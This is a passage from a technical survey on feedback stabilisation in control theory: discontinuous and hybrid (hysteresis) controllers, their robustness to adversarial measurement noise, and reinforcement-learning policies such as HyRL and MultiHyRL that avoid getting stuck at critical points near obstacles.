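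But letting continuous feedback depend on time does not help on a circle, as Bhat and Bernstein's theorem already implied. It also does not help in the system dz/dt = z²u, which can move only along circles through the target. At any time T, a continuous closed loop has carried each circle one-to-one onto itself, so some starting point has been carried to the point opposite the target. There is therefore no time by which every starting point has come close to the target. A system of this kind needs discontinuous feedback or some form of memory.

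### Solutions of a discontinuous law

When a feedback law is discontinuous, the closed-loop differential equation may have no solution. Sontag's example is dx/dt = −sign(x), where sign(x) is −1 for x < 0 and +1 for x ≥ 0. A state at x = 0 cannot stay there, because its velocity would have to be −1, and it cannot move left, because every state to the left has velocity +1. Without a solution, the question of whether the law stabilises the target has no meaning.

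Filippov's definition of a solution replaces the velocity at each state with a set of velocities. This set contains all averages of the velocities at arbitrarily close states, excluding exceptional states of zero total volume. A curve is a Filippov solution if its velocity lies in this set at almost every moment. In Sontag's example, the set at x = 0 is the interval from −1 to +1. Because this interval contains 0, the state may stay at 0, as expected when a system is pushed back from both sides.

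This definition causes trouble where the law pushes the state away from a jump on both sides. At the top of a circle, the quickest law gives +1 on one side and −1 on the other. Their average is again 0, so staying at the top is also a Filippov solution. Ancona and Bressan (1999) explain in *Patchy Vector Fields and Asymptotic Stabilization* that the Filippov solutions from a given start form a connected set, and so face the same topological obstructions as a continuous law. Coron and Rosier proved that if a discontinuous law stabilises a system in Filippov's sense, some continuous time-periodic law stabilises it too. If the velocity is affine in the command, meaning that it is the sum of a part independent of the command and a part proportional to it, a continuous memoryless law is enough. Therefore no discontinuous memoryless law stabilises the nonholonomic integrator or the circles in Filippov's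 sense.

Sample-and-hold avoids both difficulties. The controller measures the state at times t₀, t₁, t₂, …, computes u = k(x(tᵢ)), and holds it until the next measurement. The command is constant on each interval, so an ordinary solution exists, at least for a short time. In the example with −sign(x), a state that starts at 0 and is sampled every h seconds moves to −h, back to 0, and so on. At the top of a circle, the law must specify one of the two commands, and the state leaves in that direction.

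A law stabilises the target in this sense if fast enough sampling brings the state from every starting point in a bounded region to within any desired distance of the target, without large excursions on the way. The sampling interval needed depends on the region and the distance, so a fixed interval generally gives only practical stability, meaning convergence to a small neighbourhood of the target. In *Nonsmooth stabilization and its computational aspects*, Osinenko, Schmidt and Streif consider this limitation acceptable because digital controllers sample anyway and time-varying laws are harder to design.

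### The theorem of 1997

Clarke, Ledyaev and colleagues (1997), in *Asymptotic controllability implies feedback stabilization*, proved that every asymptotically controllable system has a stabilising feedback law, which may be discontinuous. A system is asymptotically controllable if, from every starting state, some control signal brings it to the target, without straying far when it starts close, and with commands that stay bounded near the target. The converse follows directly, because a stabilising law produces such a signal from each starting state. Malisoff (2004), in *Global Stabilization for Systems Evolving on Manifolds*, extended the theorem from Euclidean space to every smooth state space, including the circle and the space of rotations.

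The construction starts from a control-Lyapunov function V, a function that some available command can always decrease. Sontag had proved in 1983 that a continuous V exists exactly when the system is asymptotically controllable. V(x) can be the least total penalty for travelling from x to the target, given a suitable penalty per second. As on the circle, this function may have creases where two routes have the same total penalty.

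For dz/dt = z²u with z = x₁ + ix₂, one such function is

V = |z|² / (|z| + |x₁|)

Away from the vertical axis x₁ = 0, the better of the commands −1 and +1 makes V fall at a rate of at least |z|²/2. V has a crease on the axis. *The Stabilization Problem* shows that V cannot be smooth for this system. V is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, so on each circle it would have a highest point away from the target. If V were smooth, the slope of V along the circle would be zero there, and since the system can move only along the circle, no command could decrease V at that point.

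V has no gradient at a crease, so its definition uses proximal subgradients. These are the slopes at x of all parabolas that touch the graph of V at x and lie below it nearby. For |x| at 0, they are all the numbers from −1 to 1. For −|x| at 0, there are none, because no parabola can touch the corner of the peak from below. For every proximal subgradient ζ of V at x, some command u must make ζ·f(x, u) negative by at least a prescribed margin. At the top of a circle there is no such ζ, so the condition holds automatically.

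Clarke and his co-authors then smooth V by taking

V_α(x) = the minimum over y of V(y) + |y − x|²/(2α²)

where α is a small positive number. Let y be a state at which the minimum occurs, and let ζ = (x − y)/α². Because y is a minimum, a parabola with slope ζ touches V from below at y, so ζ is a proximal subgradient there. Some command therefore makes ζ·f(y, u) negative, and since x is close to y, the same command works at x. The feedback law picks the command that makes ζ·f(x, u) smallest.

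It remains to show that this command still works when the controller holds it for h seconds. If the state moves from x to x′ in that time, using the old y in the definition of V_α(x′) gives

V_α(x′) ≤ V_α(x) + ζ·(x′ − x) + |x′ − x|²/(2α²)

If the middle term is at most −mh and the speed is at most M, then V_α falls by at least mh − M²h²/(2α²), which is at least mh/2 when h ≤ mα²/M². A smaller α makes V_α closer to V but requires faster sampling. The full law uses different values of α in nested regions around the target and drives the state from each region into the next.

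Each command requires solving an optimisation problem, and numerical solvers only find approximate minima. An approximate y may not yield a true subgradient. *Practical sample-and-hold stabilization of nonlinear systems under approximate optimizers* (2018) gives a theorem on practical stabilisation that allows for this inaccuracy. Osinenko and his co-authors also describe a simpler method, which predicts the state at the end of the sampling interval and picks the command that makes V smallest there.

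Ancona and Bressan proved a version of the 1997 theorem without control-Lyapunov functions. They cover the state space with overlapping patches, each with a constant command, and rank the patches. In every state, the controller uses the command of the highest-ranked patch containing that state. At the edge of a patch the velocity points inwards, except where a higher-ranked patch takes over, so the state can move to a higher-ranked patch but never to a lower-ranked one. These laws have ordinary solutions. On a circle, one patch can cover everything except the target, with a command that turns the state clockwise. A higher-ranked patch then covers the left half, with a command that turns the state counterclockwise. The equation has two solutions starting from the top, one in each direction, and none that stays there.

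For driftless systems with perfect measurements, allowing jumps in the feedback law adds very few starting states from which the system converges to the target. *The Stabilization Problem* also presents a theorem that every asymptotically controllable driftless system has a continuous law that keeps the target stable and brings the system to it from almost every starting state. For the circles, u = −x₁ is such a law. Under this law, a state on the vertical axis stays where it is, and the system converges to the target from everywhere else.

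### An adversary at a critical point

Measurement noise makes the discontinuous laws much less attractive. Sontag, who calls such laws "fussy", notes that the stabilising law on the circles can chatter just as the vehicle did at the dividing line. If errors consistently put the measured state on the wrong side of the top, the true state oscillates around the top and never reaches the target.

The same problem affects every memoryless law with a critical point, continuous or not. Suppose a point moves along a line or circle with velocity u = k(x), and an adversary can misreport its position by up to e. Let p be a critical point, and let the true position start within r of p, where r is less than e. Arbitrarily close to p there is a position a where the velocity k(a) is to the left, and a position b where k(b) is to the right. The adversary picks a and b within e − r of p, so that both are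 within e of every position within r of p. It reports a until the point reaches p − r, then b until the point reaches p + r, and repeats this forever, so the point never gets further than r from p.

For a continuous law with a stuck equilibrium p, the adversary can report p every time. The command is then always zero, and the point stays where it is, however steep the law is. With perfect measurements, the law u = −L sin θ on the circle fails from a single start. Adversarial errors of up to 0.01 radian enlarge this to an arc of failing starts 0.02 radian long, about 0.3 per cent of the circle, for every L.

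In the road example, sensor noise has a far larger effect than the policy's limited steepness. With k = 100 per metre and perfect sensors, the car collided only if it started in a band much narrower than a proton. An adversary who can add errors of up to one centimetre to the sensor readings can hold the car within a centimetre of the dividing line until it hits the obstacle. This widens the band to about two centimetres, and larger weights cannot narrow it.

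In higher dimensions, Filippov's solutions describe what an adversary can achieve. Coron and his co-authors recall a result based on work by Hermes. If f changes at a bounded rate with the state, then for any Filippov solution and any e > 0, some measurement errors no larger than e keep the real system, started from the same state, within e of that solution. If opposing velocities around a critical point average to zero, one Filippov solution stays at the critical point, and the adversary can keep the real state within e of that point. If they average to movement along the dividing line, as on the road, the adversary can make the vehicle follow the line.

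The nonholonomic integrator has critical points along the whole axis x₁ = x₂ = 0. Malisoff and Sontag, in *Asymptotic Controllability and Input-to-State Stabilization*, give it the control-Lyapunov function

V = (r − |x₃|)² + x₃², where r = √(x₁² + x₂²)

On the axis, away from the target, V falls equally fast in every horizontal direction. A law that follows V downhill has to push the state off the axis in some direction, but it pushes nearby states on opposite sides of the axis in opposite directions. If measurement errors keep placing the state on the wrong side, the law pushes it back toward the axis, so it stays nearby and x₃ hardly changes.

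Random errors are much less harmful than errors that depend on the state in a way that keeps steering the point back to the critical point. Consider the quickest law on the circle, with independent measurement errors spread evenly between −e and e. At a distance x < e from the top, the sensor reports the correct side with probability 1/2 + x/(2e), so the average velocity is x/e, away from the top. Noise moves the point off the top, and the law then drives it further away. With e = 0.01 and a thousand measurements a second, a point that starts exactly at the top typically gets beyond the reach of the errors after about 0.02 seconds.

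### When a jump is robust

Some jumps are harmless even with adversarial noise. In the two-parabola example, the law jumps from −1 to +1 at x = 1.5, but both commands move the state towards the target on both sides of the jump. If a measurement error puts the state on the wrong side, the controller applies the other command, which also works. There is no critical point, because the law does not send neighbouring states in opposing directions.

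Ledyaev and Sontag showed that a system has a feedback law with this kind of robustness if and only if it has a continuously differentiable control-Lyapunov function. The law must tolerate errors in both measurements and commands up to some size, which may depend on the region of starting states and the desired accuracy but must not shrink as the controller samples faster.

If V is continuously differentiable, k(x) can be defined as the command u that minimises ∇V(x)·f(x, u). With a small measurement error e, the controller applies the best command for x + e. Because ∇V and f are continuous, this command also decreases V at x, even if k jumps between the two states. If V has a crease, its gradient changes abruptly there, and a command that decreases V on one side may increase it on the other. For the converse, Ledyaev and Sontag showed that a robust law must stabilise the system even under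 all averages of the commands at nearby states. A theorem on Lyapunov functions for such averaged systems then guarantees that a smooth V exists.

Artstein proved in 1983 that if a system's velocity is affine in the command and the system has a differentiable control-Lyapunov function, then it has a stabilising law that is continuous everywhere except perhaps at the target. Together with the result above, this means that if a discontinuous law for an affine system is robust in this sense, a law that is continuous away from the target can also stabilise the system. Where a jump away from the target is unavoidable, as on the circles, an adversary can defeat every memoryless law with arbitrarily small errors if the controller samples fast enough.

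Systems that are not affine can need a jump and still tolerate noise. The example with the parabolas is one. Sontag gives another, with three state variables:

dx₁/dt = u₂u₃, dx₂/dt = u₁u₃, dx₃/dt = u₁u₂

The squared distance to the target is a smooth control-Lyapunov function. For example, if x₁ is not zero, then setting u₁ = 0 and choosing u₂u₃ with the opposite sign to x₁ moves the state closer to the target. But Brockett's condition fails, because no control produces a velocity whose first entry is zero and whose other two entries are nonzero. A zero first entry requires u₂ or u₃ to be zero, which makes another entry zero as well.

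Errors in the command are less of a problem than errors in the measurement. According to Sontag, the 1997 laws already tolerate small actuator errors and small errors in the model f. The smooth periodic law for the nonholonomic integrator also tolerates sufficiently small measurement errors, because it is continuous and its target is asymptotically stable. But the margin is small. At x₃ = 0.2, that law reduces x₃ by only about five millionths per second on average, which a small sensor bias can outweigh.

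A continuous law does not always protect a system against larger measurement errors. Malisoff and Sontag describe Freeman's counterexample, a system in the plane that a continuous law can stabilise, but for which no continuous memoryless law ensures that bounded measurement errors cause only bounded deviations. *Input-to-state stability with respect to measurement disturbances for one-dimensional systems* (1999) proves that if a continuous law that does not depend on time stabilises an affine system with one state variable, then a continuous law that varies periodically with time can give the system this protection. It also gives examples in which the dependence on time is necessary.

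### Sampling neither too slowly nor too fast

The adversary succeeds because the controller updates its command before the state has moved far enough from the critical point. Holding each command longer prevents this. On the circle, suppose the law commands u = ±1 and the measurement errors are smaller than e. The sensor can report the wrong side of the top only if the point is within e of it. If the controller holds its command for more than 2e seconds, the point moves by more than 2e and ends up more than e from the top, even if it crosses the top on the way. The sensor reports the correct side from then on, so the controller can choose the wrong direction at most once.

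The interval must not be too long either, because near the target the point can overshoot by as far as it travels between measurements. With errors of up to 0.01 radian and an interval slightly longer than 0.02 seconds, this law keeps the point within about 0.03 radian of the target.

Sontag proved that the same compromise works for every asymptotically controllable system. A law of the 1997 type brings the system from any state in a given bounded region to within a given distance of the target and keeps it there, provided that no sampling interval is longer than δ and no error exceeds κ times the shortest interval. Here δ and κ are positive constants that depend on the region and the distance.

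The condition on the errors follows from the estimate for V_α. With perfect measurements, V_α falls by at least mh/2 over an interval of length h. An error of size e changes V_α by at most Λe, where Λ is the Lipschitz constant of V_α, and this can happen at both the start and the end of the interval. V_α therefore still falls if e is less than roughly mh/(4Λ). The permitted error shrinks to zero with h, which is why this theorem does not contradict Ledyaev and Sontag's. *Clocks and Insensitivity to Small Measurement Errors* (1999) concludes more broadly that if any feedback, even one with memory and a clock, can stabilise a system, then slow enough sampling can bring the system close to the target despite small errors.

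Slow sampling does not stop a continuous policy on the circle from getting stuck. If the adversary always reports that the state is at the unwanted equilibrium, the command is zero in every sampling interval, however long. Avoiding this requires both a jump in the policy, so that every reported position near the top produces a clearly nonzero command, and a hold, so that the command lasts.

Holding a command is a simple form of memory, since the command depends on an earlier measurement. The designer must know a bound on the errors and accept that the controller cannot react between measurements. A car that moves sideways at one metre per second and updates its steering 50 times a second can tolerate lateral errors of just under one centimetre at the dividing line. To tolerate errors of up to 10 centimetres, it would have to hold each command for more than 0.2 seconds, during which it could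 not respond to a gust or a pedestrian. Ledyaev and Sontag also designed a controller that predicts the state with an internal model and resets the prediction only when it differs substantially from the measurements. Another option is to remember the chosen direction and switch only well past the boundary. Prieur (2006), in *Robust Stabilization of Nonlinear Control Systems by Means of Hybrid Feedbacks*, reports that feedback combining continuous and discrete variables in this way is robust to measurement noise on the circles.

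## Hysteresis and reinforcement learning: trained policies at critical points, 2001 to 2026

A thermostat that switched the heating on below 20 degrees and off above it would switch constantly when the room was near 20. Real thermostats switch the heating on at, say, 19 degrees and off at 21, and leave it as it is in between. This is hysteresis, and it needs one bit of memory because between 19 and 21 degrees the temperature alone does not determine whether the heating is on.

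From about 2000, Prieur used hysteresis to make feedback robust to measurement noise. The controller stores a bit q that selects one of two feedback laws. Each law works in its own region of states, and the two regions overlap. The controller flips q only when the measured state leaves the current law's region. Control theorists call the closed loop a hybrid system because the state x changes continuously while q jumps.

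### Why the overlap stops chattering

On the circle, let law 0 turn the point clockwise and law 1 turn it counterclockwise. Law 0 can be used from 0 to 1.13π, and law 1 from 0.87π to 2π. The two regions overlap in an interval 0.26π wide (about 0.82 radians), centred on the point opposite the target.

Suppose that no measurement is off by more than e. The controller drops law 0 only when the measured angle exceeds 1.13π, so the true angle is then above 1.13π − e. Law 1 increases the angle from there, so every later measurement is above 1.13π − 2e. The controller would return to law 0 only after a measurement below 0.87π, which cannot happen if 2e is less than 0.26π, the width of the overlap. With errors of up to 0.4 radian (23 degrees), even ones chosen by an adversary, the bit therefore flips at most once on the way to the target, no matter how often the controller measures.

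At the target, the two regions meet without overlapping, so q may flip rapidly there. This is harmless because each law pushes the point towards the target from its own side.

The drawback is that some starting points take the slower route. A point just inside 1.13π with q = 0 travels clockwise for 3.55 seconds, although going counterclockwise would take 2.73 seconds.

Neither law has to change sign near the opposite point, so a continuous network with modest weights can represent each one. The state of the closed loop is now the pair (θ, q), and these pairs form two separate arcs. The topological obstruction disappears because an arc, unlike a circle, can shrink to a point within itself. Bhat and Bernstein's theorem ruled out continuous memory for this task, but it does not apply to a bit because a bit cannot pass through intermediate values.

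Mayhew, Sanfelice and Teel applied the idea to rotations in *Quaternion-Based Hybrid Controller for Robust Global Attitude Tracking* (2011). Their controller stores a sign h that determines whether it steers the quaternion towards 1 or −1. It flips h only when h times the quaternion's first component falls below −δ, where δ is a small positive number. With δ = 0.1, the body turns the long way round only if the long way is at most 191 degrees. The unwinding controller could make it turn 350 degrees.

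### From the circle to every controllable system

Prieur proved that hysteresis can stabilise every asymptotically controllable system despite small measurement errors. The construction adds hysteresis between Ancona and Bressan's ranked patches, so it may need infinitely many stored values instead of one bit. The tolerated error depends on the region of starting states and the required accuracy, but not on the sampling rate. This is an advantage over Sontag's sampled laws, whose tolerance shrinks to zero as sampling gets faster.

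For some systems two stored values are enough. One is the system

dx₁/dt = u₁, dx₂/dt = u₂, dx₃/dt = x₂u₁

which a change of coordinates turns into the nonholonomic integrator. Close to the target, Prieur uses a law such as u₁ = −x₁, u₂ = −5x₂ + 9x₃/x₁. It shrinks x₁ exponentially, and the ratios x₂/x₁ and x₃/x₁² as well. It fails when x₁ is zero and x₃ is not, so a second law first drives x₁ away from zero at constant speed while it reduces x₂. The controller changes to the first law when the ratios fall below an inner threshold, and returns to the second only if they rise above an outer one.

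If the system starts at x₁ = x₂ = 0 and x₃ = 0.2 and the second law runs for one second, the first law then brings x₃ down to 0.02 in another 1.3 seconds. The smooth periodic law described earlier needed more than three years for a comparable correction. Dividing by x₁ makes the faster correction possible, but it also means that no network with a fixed Lipschitz constant can reproduce the law all the way to the target.

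In 2005, Prieur, Goebel and Teel extended the general theorem to compact target sets in *Results on robust stabilization of asymptotically controllable systems by hybrid feedback*. They also point out that noise can leave the controller with no permitted move. Suppose a rule lets the controller keep its law only when the measured x is at most 0, and switch only when the measured x is at least 0. If the true x is 0 and the measurement error is −1 at the first instant and +1 from then on, the controller may not switch at the first instant and may not keep its law past that instant. The regions for keeping and switching must therefore overlap enough that every state lies well inside at least one of them. Goebel and Teel (2009) gave a more direct construction for general measurement errors in *Direct Design of Robustly Asymptotically Stabilizing Hybrid Feedback*.

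Designers often already have a good control law for each alternative and lack only a rule for switching between them. Sanfelice, Messina and colleagues gave such a rule in 2006, in *Robust hybrid controllers for continuous-time systems with applications to obstacle avoidance*, for laws that each have a Lyapunov function. Their example is a robot arm that must carry objects to either of two destinations, at (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Always going to the nearer destination creates critical points all along the line halfway between them. Under the hybrid rule, the arm may change destination once the Lyapunov function for its current destination is 1.3 times the other, and must change by the time it is twice the other. If both functions are squared distances, an arm heading left keeps heading left until it is at least 0.066 to the right of the midpoint, so errors smaller than this cannot cause chattering.

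### PPO on the circle and DQN at an obstacle

De Priester and colleagues introduced hysteresis to reinforcement learning in 2022. They first showed that two standard algorithms produce policies that fail under small noise. PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains a policy with a Gaussian head, whose mean command varies continuously with the state. DQN (deep Q-network) trains a network to estimate the total future reward of each command on a finite list, then picks the command with the highest estimate, so the command can jump.

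PPO was trained on the circle task from Sanfelice, Teel and Goebel's *Supervising a Family of Hybrid Controllers for Robust Global Asymptotic Stabilization*. The reward, −|θ|/π, was 0 at the target and −1 at the opposite point. PPO learned approximately the feedback law that reaches the target fastest. With noise of magnitude 0.1 in the measured coordinates, the point reached the target from starts at 144 and 198 degrees, but from 180 degrees it was still near its starting position after four seconds.

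DQN steered the vehicle, which moved forward at constant speed, by choosing a sideways velocity of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. The target was three units ahead, behind the obstacle. The learned policy passed the obstacle on the side where the vehicle started. With noise of magnitude 0.1 in the sideways position y, the vehicle passed the obstacle when it started from y = 0.15 or y = −0.15, but crashed into it when it started from y = 0. Allowing the command to jump therefore did not ensure that the vehicle would avoid the obstacle under this noise.

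The remedy, Hysteresis-Based RL (HyRL), starts from the trained policy. It locates the critical points by searching for neighbouring starting points whose trajectories move apart and stay apart. On the circle, it finds the point opposite the target, which separates the half where the policy turns clockwise from the half where it turns counterclockwise.

HyRL then enlarges each half. Starting from states near the critical point, it runs the closed loop under the clockwise law backwards in time for half a second. This backward motion crosses the critical point and reaches states on the far side from which the clockwise law would soon carry the system back across. Adding these states to the clockwise half gives the region [0, 1.13π]. The same procedure with the counterclockwise law gives [0.87π, 2π). HyRL then trains a new policy on each region and joins the two policies with a stored bit, as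 described above.

De Priester and colleagues argue that this second round of training is no more demanding than the first. The new policies start from the weights of the old one, and neither has to learn opposite commands for neighbouring states, which is hard for a continuous network.

They repeated both tests from five starting points with each initial value of q, using the same noise for the old and new controllers. PPO again got stuck opposite the target, and DQN again crashed. HyRL reached the target every time. From 0.9π and 1.1π, its direction depended on the initial q, which confirms that both points lie in the overlap.

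The safety margin is less certain at the obstacle than on the circle, where the overlap is four times the required width. De Priester and colleagues require the overlap to be wider than the noise magnitude, and from their runs they infer an overlap of at least 0.11 for noise of 0.1. But the error can take either sign, so measurements of the same position can differ by up to 0.2, and the overlap has to exceed 0.2 to rule out chattering. If it were only 0.11 wide, a vehicle in the middle could appear to be outside either region, depending on the sign of the error. The true overlap may be wide enough, since 0.11 is only a lower bound.

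HyRL also depends on finding every critical point. This is easy when the state is a single angle and feasible when it is a vehicle's sideways and forward position. In a system with twelve state variables, the critical points typically form an eleven-dimensional surface, and any part of it that the search misses has no overlap.

### Why adversarial training does not help

Policies are often made more robust by training them against an adversary who perturbs their observations. The trained policy is still memoryless, so if it has critical points, an adversary can still keep the system close to them. Sanfelice and colleagues proved this in any dimension without the averaged solutions that earlier proofs used. Their theorem assumes only that the state space is divided into parts, and that near every point of the dividing set there are initial states whose trajectories remain in different parts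 for some time. Then for every ε > 0 and every initial state within ε of the dividing set, some sequence of observation errors no larger than ε keeps the state within ε of that set. In the obstacle problem, the errors can keep it there until a crash is unavoidable. The theorem covers both continuous and discontinuous laws, so it applies whichever kind the training produces.

Adversarial training can move the critical point on the circle but cannot remove it. On the road, it might find a policy that always passes on the left, which has no critical point at that obstacle. No such policy exists when the vehicle must be able to reach its target from all around a free-standing obstacle, because some starting points lie directly behind the obstacle and the policy must send the vehicle around different sides from points near them.

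The same training can still be useful far from any critical point, where a policy may react too strongly to noise. *MultiHyRL* (De Priester, Bell and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that these methods improve robustness in general, and objects only that the methods keep a continuous or memoryless discrete policy.

### Many obstacles

MultiHyRL extends the method to a vehicle among several round obstacles. The vehicle controls its forward velocity and turning rate, so it can stop. The policy receives the distance to the target, the angle between the vehicle's heading and the target's direction, and a small overhead image of the surroundings.

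The algorithm trains on a single obstacle. It finds the critical points, which lie in front of the obstacle, on the side facing a vehicle that is heading for the target. It then builds two overlapping regions and trains one policy to pass clockwise and one to pass counterclockwise. A change of coordinates maps the regions to every other obstacle. The controller stores the side on which to pass and the number of the obstacle it is avoiding. The areas assigned to neighbouring obstacles also overlap, so noise cannot make the controller alternate between obstacles.

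De Priester and colleagues compared this controller with an ordinary PPO policy in two simulated courses, one with eight obstacles and one with ten. They ran four noise settings:

| Setting | Error in each position coordinate | Error in heading (radians) |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0 | 0 |
| Position only | 0.2 | 0 |
| Heading only | 0 | 0.3 |
| Both | 0.05 | 0.1 |

The errors changed sign at every measurement, which is the pattern that causes chattering near a dividing line.

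Even without noise, the PPO policy got stuck in front of an obstacle from a few starts, as expected of a continuous policy. With noise, it got stuck from many more. MultiHyRL reached the target from every start in all four settings. Without noise, it usually took a slightly longer path than PPO because it sometimes passed an obstacle on the longer side.

In the runs without noise, the equilibria in front of the obstacles may be unstable, or they may attract whole regions, which better training could prevent. Simulations of limited length do not show which is the case.

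The layouts were favourable because all obstacles had the same radius, stood still, and were so far apart that the image never showed more than one. If the image covers a square 2 metres wide, neighbouring obstacles must be more than 2.8 metres apart, and each must be more than 1.4 metres from the target. A corridor or a crowd would not meet these conditions. In additional simulations, the controller handled obstacles of different sizes and moving obstacles, provided that they moved no faster than the vehicle.

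The noise affected only the vehicle's estimate of its position and heading, so the image shifted and turned but was never blurred or partly hidden. The vehicle's heading also forms a circle and so has its own critical point, which MultiHyRL does not address. De Priester and colleagues suggest applying HyRL's circle procedure to it. Like the tests of HyRL, all of these were simulations with simple equations of motion, so it is still unclear how well the regions would work on a real vehicle with delays and slipping wheels.

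### A timer instead of regions

De Priester and Sanfelice (2025), in *A Timer-Based Hybrid Supervisor for Robust, Chatter-Free Policy Switching*, developed a method that does not require knowing the critical points in advance. It chooses among several policies, each with its own value function. This is a network that estimates the future reward of following the policy from a given state, discounted so that later rewards count for less. The obvious way to choose is to always use the policy with the highest value.

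In the first example, a state z moves along a line with dz/dt = u, and it may settle at either −1 or 1. One policy sets u = −1 − z and leads to −1, and the other sets u = 1 − z and leads to 1. The two policies have equal value at z = 0, which is a critical point. Every 0.05 seconds, the supervisor chose a policy and the simulated error switched between +0.3 and −0.3. When the state started near zero, it chattered around zero and reached neither target.

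The new supervisor adds a timer. Whenever it selects a policy, it uses a noise-free model of the system to predict how the state will evolve under that policy. The minimum time before the next switch is the predicted time until another policy's value is better by a set fraction, here 10 per cent, or half a second if that is shorter. In a test with the same noise, the state settled at one of the targets from every starting point tried.

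These errors followed a fixed schedule, and an adversary who watches the state could do more damage. Suppose the adversary waits until each half-second has passed and then reports the wrong side of zero. In half a second, the state moves from about 0.24 on one side of zero to about 0.24 on the other, where an error of 0.3 is still large enough to misreport the side, so the state swings back and forth forever. Preventing this takes a minimum time of somewhat more than 0.6 seconds. De Priester and Sanfelice's rule of thumb requires only enough time for the state to move by the size of the error at top speed, which is 0.3 seconds here. The example does not contradict their theorem, which guarantees robustness only to errors up to some positive size.

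In a second test, the state moved in a plane with four targets, and a rippled reward made the boundaries between the policies' areas irregular. The obvious supervisor chattered from at least one start even without noise. A supervisor with a fixed waiting time of half a second did better, but from some starts the state got stuck moving back and forth between two areas. The supervisor with the predicted waiting time brought the state to a target from every tested start.

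The theorem assumes that each policy, on its own, makes its target globally asymptotically stable. A continuous policy can do this on the line and in the plane, but not on the circle or in a room with a free-standing pillar. The theorem therefore covers the choice between several destinations in open space, while the circle and the room with the pillar still need overlapping regions. The supervisor also needs a model of the system and must compute a prediction at every switch.

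### Bad orbits that continuity does not force

A trained policy can also fail for reasons unrelated to topology. In *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations* (2023), Cyranka, Church and Lessard searched for the worst trajectories of controllers with good average scores. They studied two standard tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a moving cart. The controllers were deep networks, small networks that imitated the deep ones, and short formulas. They used an evolutionary search to look for starting states that led to very low reward, then a computer-assisted proof to establish that the trajectory exists and is not a product of rounding errors.

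On the pendulum, the reward per step is roughly minus the squared angle from upright. The table gives mean rewards over 200 steps for two numerical methods of simulating the same pendulum, with a time step of 0.05 seconds. Training used the first method. The last column gives the worst total reward that the search found over 1,000 steps with the first method.

| Controller | Mean, training method | Mean, other method | Worst found, 1,000 steps |
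|---|---|---|---|
| Deep network | −149 | −138 | −426 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | −157 | −304 | −927 |
| Formula from an earlier study | −150 | −703 | −874 |

The three controllers score almost equally well in the first column, but the formula does far worse when the simulation method changes. Cyranka and colleagues traced this to periodic orbits, in which the pendulum oscillates forever and never comes to rest upright. They proved that such orbits exist for the formula under the other method, and under the training method with shorter time steps. The orbits attract nearby trajectories, so a set of starting states with positive volume leads to them.

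Continuity does not make these orbits inevitable. The formula divides by the cosine of the angle, so its torque jumps where the pendulum is horizontal, and the theorem on rotations does not apply to it. The orbits also depend on the controller, since the search found no stable periodic orbit for the deep network on the pendulum.

One of the formulas that Cyranka and colleagues derived themselves fails in the other way. Its worst total reward over 1,000 steps was −9,869.6, or −π² per step, which is the reward for hanging straight down, motionless and without torque. The search had evidently found an equilibrium where the pendulum stays stuck. The formula contains no division by a variable and is continuous, so it must have an equilibrium somewhere other than upright.

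Hysteresis deals with the forced equilibrium but not with an attracting orbit inside one of the two regions. Both of HyRL's new policies are trained networks that could have such orbits, so a designer who adds a stored bit still has to check that each policy converges within its own region. Average reward is a poor check, as the first column of the table shows.

Some unwanted orbits matter little in practice. For the pole on the cart, Cyranka and colleagues proved that the deep network has periodic orbits in which the pole stays nearly upright and sways slightly, so the target is not asymptotically stable. In *Intrinsic Closed-Loop Practical Asymptotic Stability in Discrete-Time Reinforcement Learning*, De Priester and Sanfelice (2026) prove a guarantee that allows such behaviour. In deterministic tasks with continuous commands, a policy that is close to optimal for the ordinary discounted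 reward brings the system into a bounded neighbourhood of the target. The neighbourhood shrinks to the target as the approximation error goes to zero and the discount factor then goes to one. Engineers therefore often do not need to change the training objective to get a stable result.

However, a continuous policy cannot be close to optimal at every state of the circle. A system that starts at the policy's unwanted equilibrium stays there and receives a poor reward forever, while the optimal policy would move it away at once. More training does not close that gap, so the guarantee cannot extend to every starting state on the circle.

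### Buridan's donkey

A controller with hysteresis still has to decide whether the measured state has left the current region. Lamport (1984), in *Buridan's Principle*, argues that no physical device can make a discrete decision from a continuous range of inputs within a bounded time. The principle is named after Buridan's donkey, which starves between two bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either.

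Suppose the bales are at 0 and 1, and let A(x) be the donkey's position after a fixed time if it starts at x. A donkey that starts at a bale stays there, so A(0) = 0 and A(1) = 1. If the laws of physics make A continuous, it takes every value between 0 and 1, so there is a range of starting points from which the donkey has not reached either bale. This is true for any fixed time, however long, so from some starting points the donkey starves.

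Lamport also discusses a driver approaching a tree in the middle of the road, who may hit it at constant speed or slow down and stall in front of it. These are the two failures of continuous policies, but Lamport derives them for the whole physical system, including any memory and electronics. A rule such as "stop if undecided" does not help, because the driver must then decide whether he is undecided. Random vibrations do not help either, since they are as likely to push the system into indecision as out of it.

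The objection is correct, and it applies to the circuits that store q. While a circuit is settling, its voltage may stay between the levels for 0 and 1, and different circuits may read it as different values. Computer designers met this problem when a computer had to determine whether a signal from an external device had arrived before or after an instruction. Lamport explains that either answer is acceptable in this case, and the only danger is not having one in time. Designers therefore give the circuit extra time to settle. In a well-designed circuit, the probability that it has not settled falls exponentially with time. If that probability halves every nanosecond, for example, it is about one in 10³⁰⁰ after a microsecond.

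The overlap likewise lets a controller delay switching. At 1.13π on the circle, both laws bring the point to the target, so the controller can flip q now or a little later. Until then, it can keep using the old law, which moves the point back into that law's region. On the road, the car must commit while it can still clear the obstacle, but a deadline of a tenth of a second leaves the circuit ample time.

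A memoryless policy has no such margin at a critical point, because it decides again with every measurement. With hysteresis, Lamport's argument still implies that some combination of position and circuit voltages sends the car into the obstacle. But the set of these combinations is extremely thin, and a one-centimetre sensor error no longer widens it to two centimetres of road.

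## Safety constraints: forced collisions and stuck points at obstacles, 2020 to 2026

A controller with hysteresis can commit to one side of an obstacle, but hysteresis does not guarantee that it will avoid a collision. Ordinary reinforcement learning does not guarantee this either, because the collision penalty is only one part of the total reward. Engineers who need a firm limit can add a safety filter, which corrects each command just before it reaches the motors, or use safe reinforcement learning, which trains the policy itself to satisfy the constraint. However, continuity can cause a filtered policy to stall in front of an obstacle and a policy trained for safety to drive into it.

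### How a safety filter works

Suppose the system obeys dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, and h is a differentiable function that is negative at unsafe states and zero or positive at safe ones. The filter limits how fast h may fall:

∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x))

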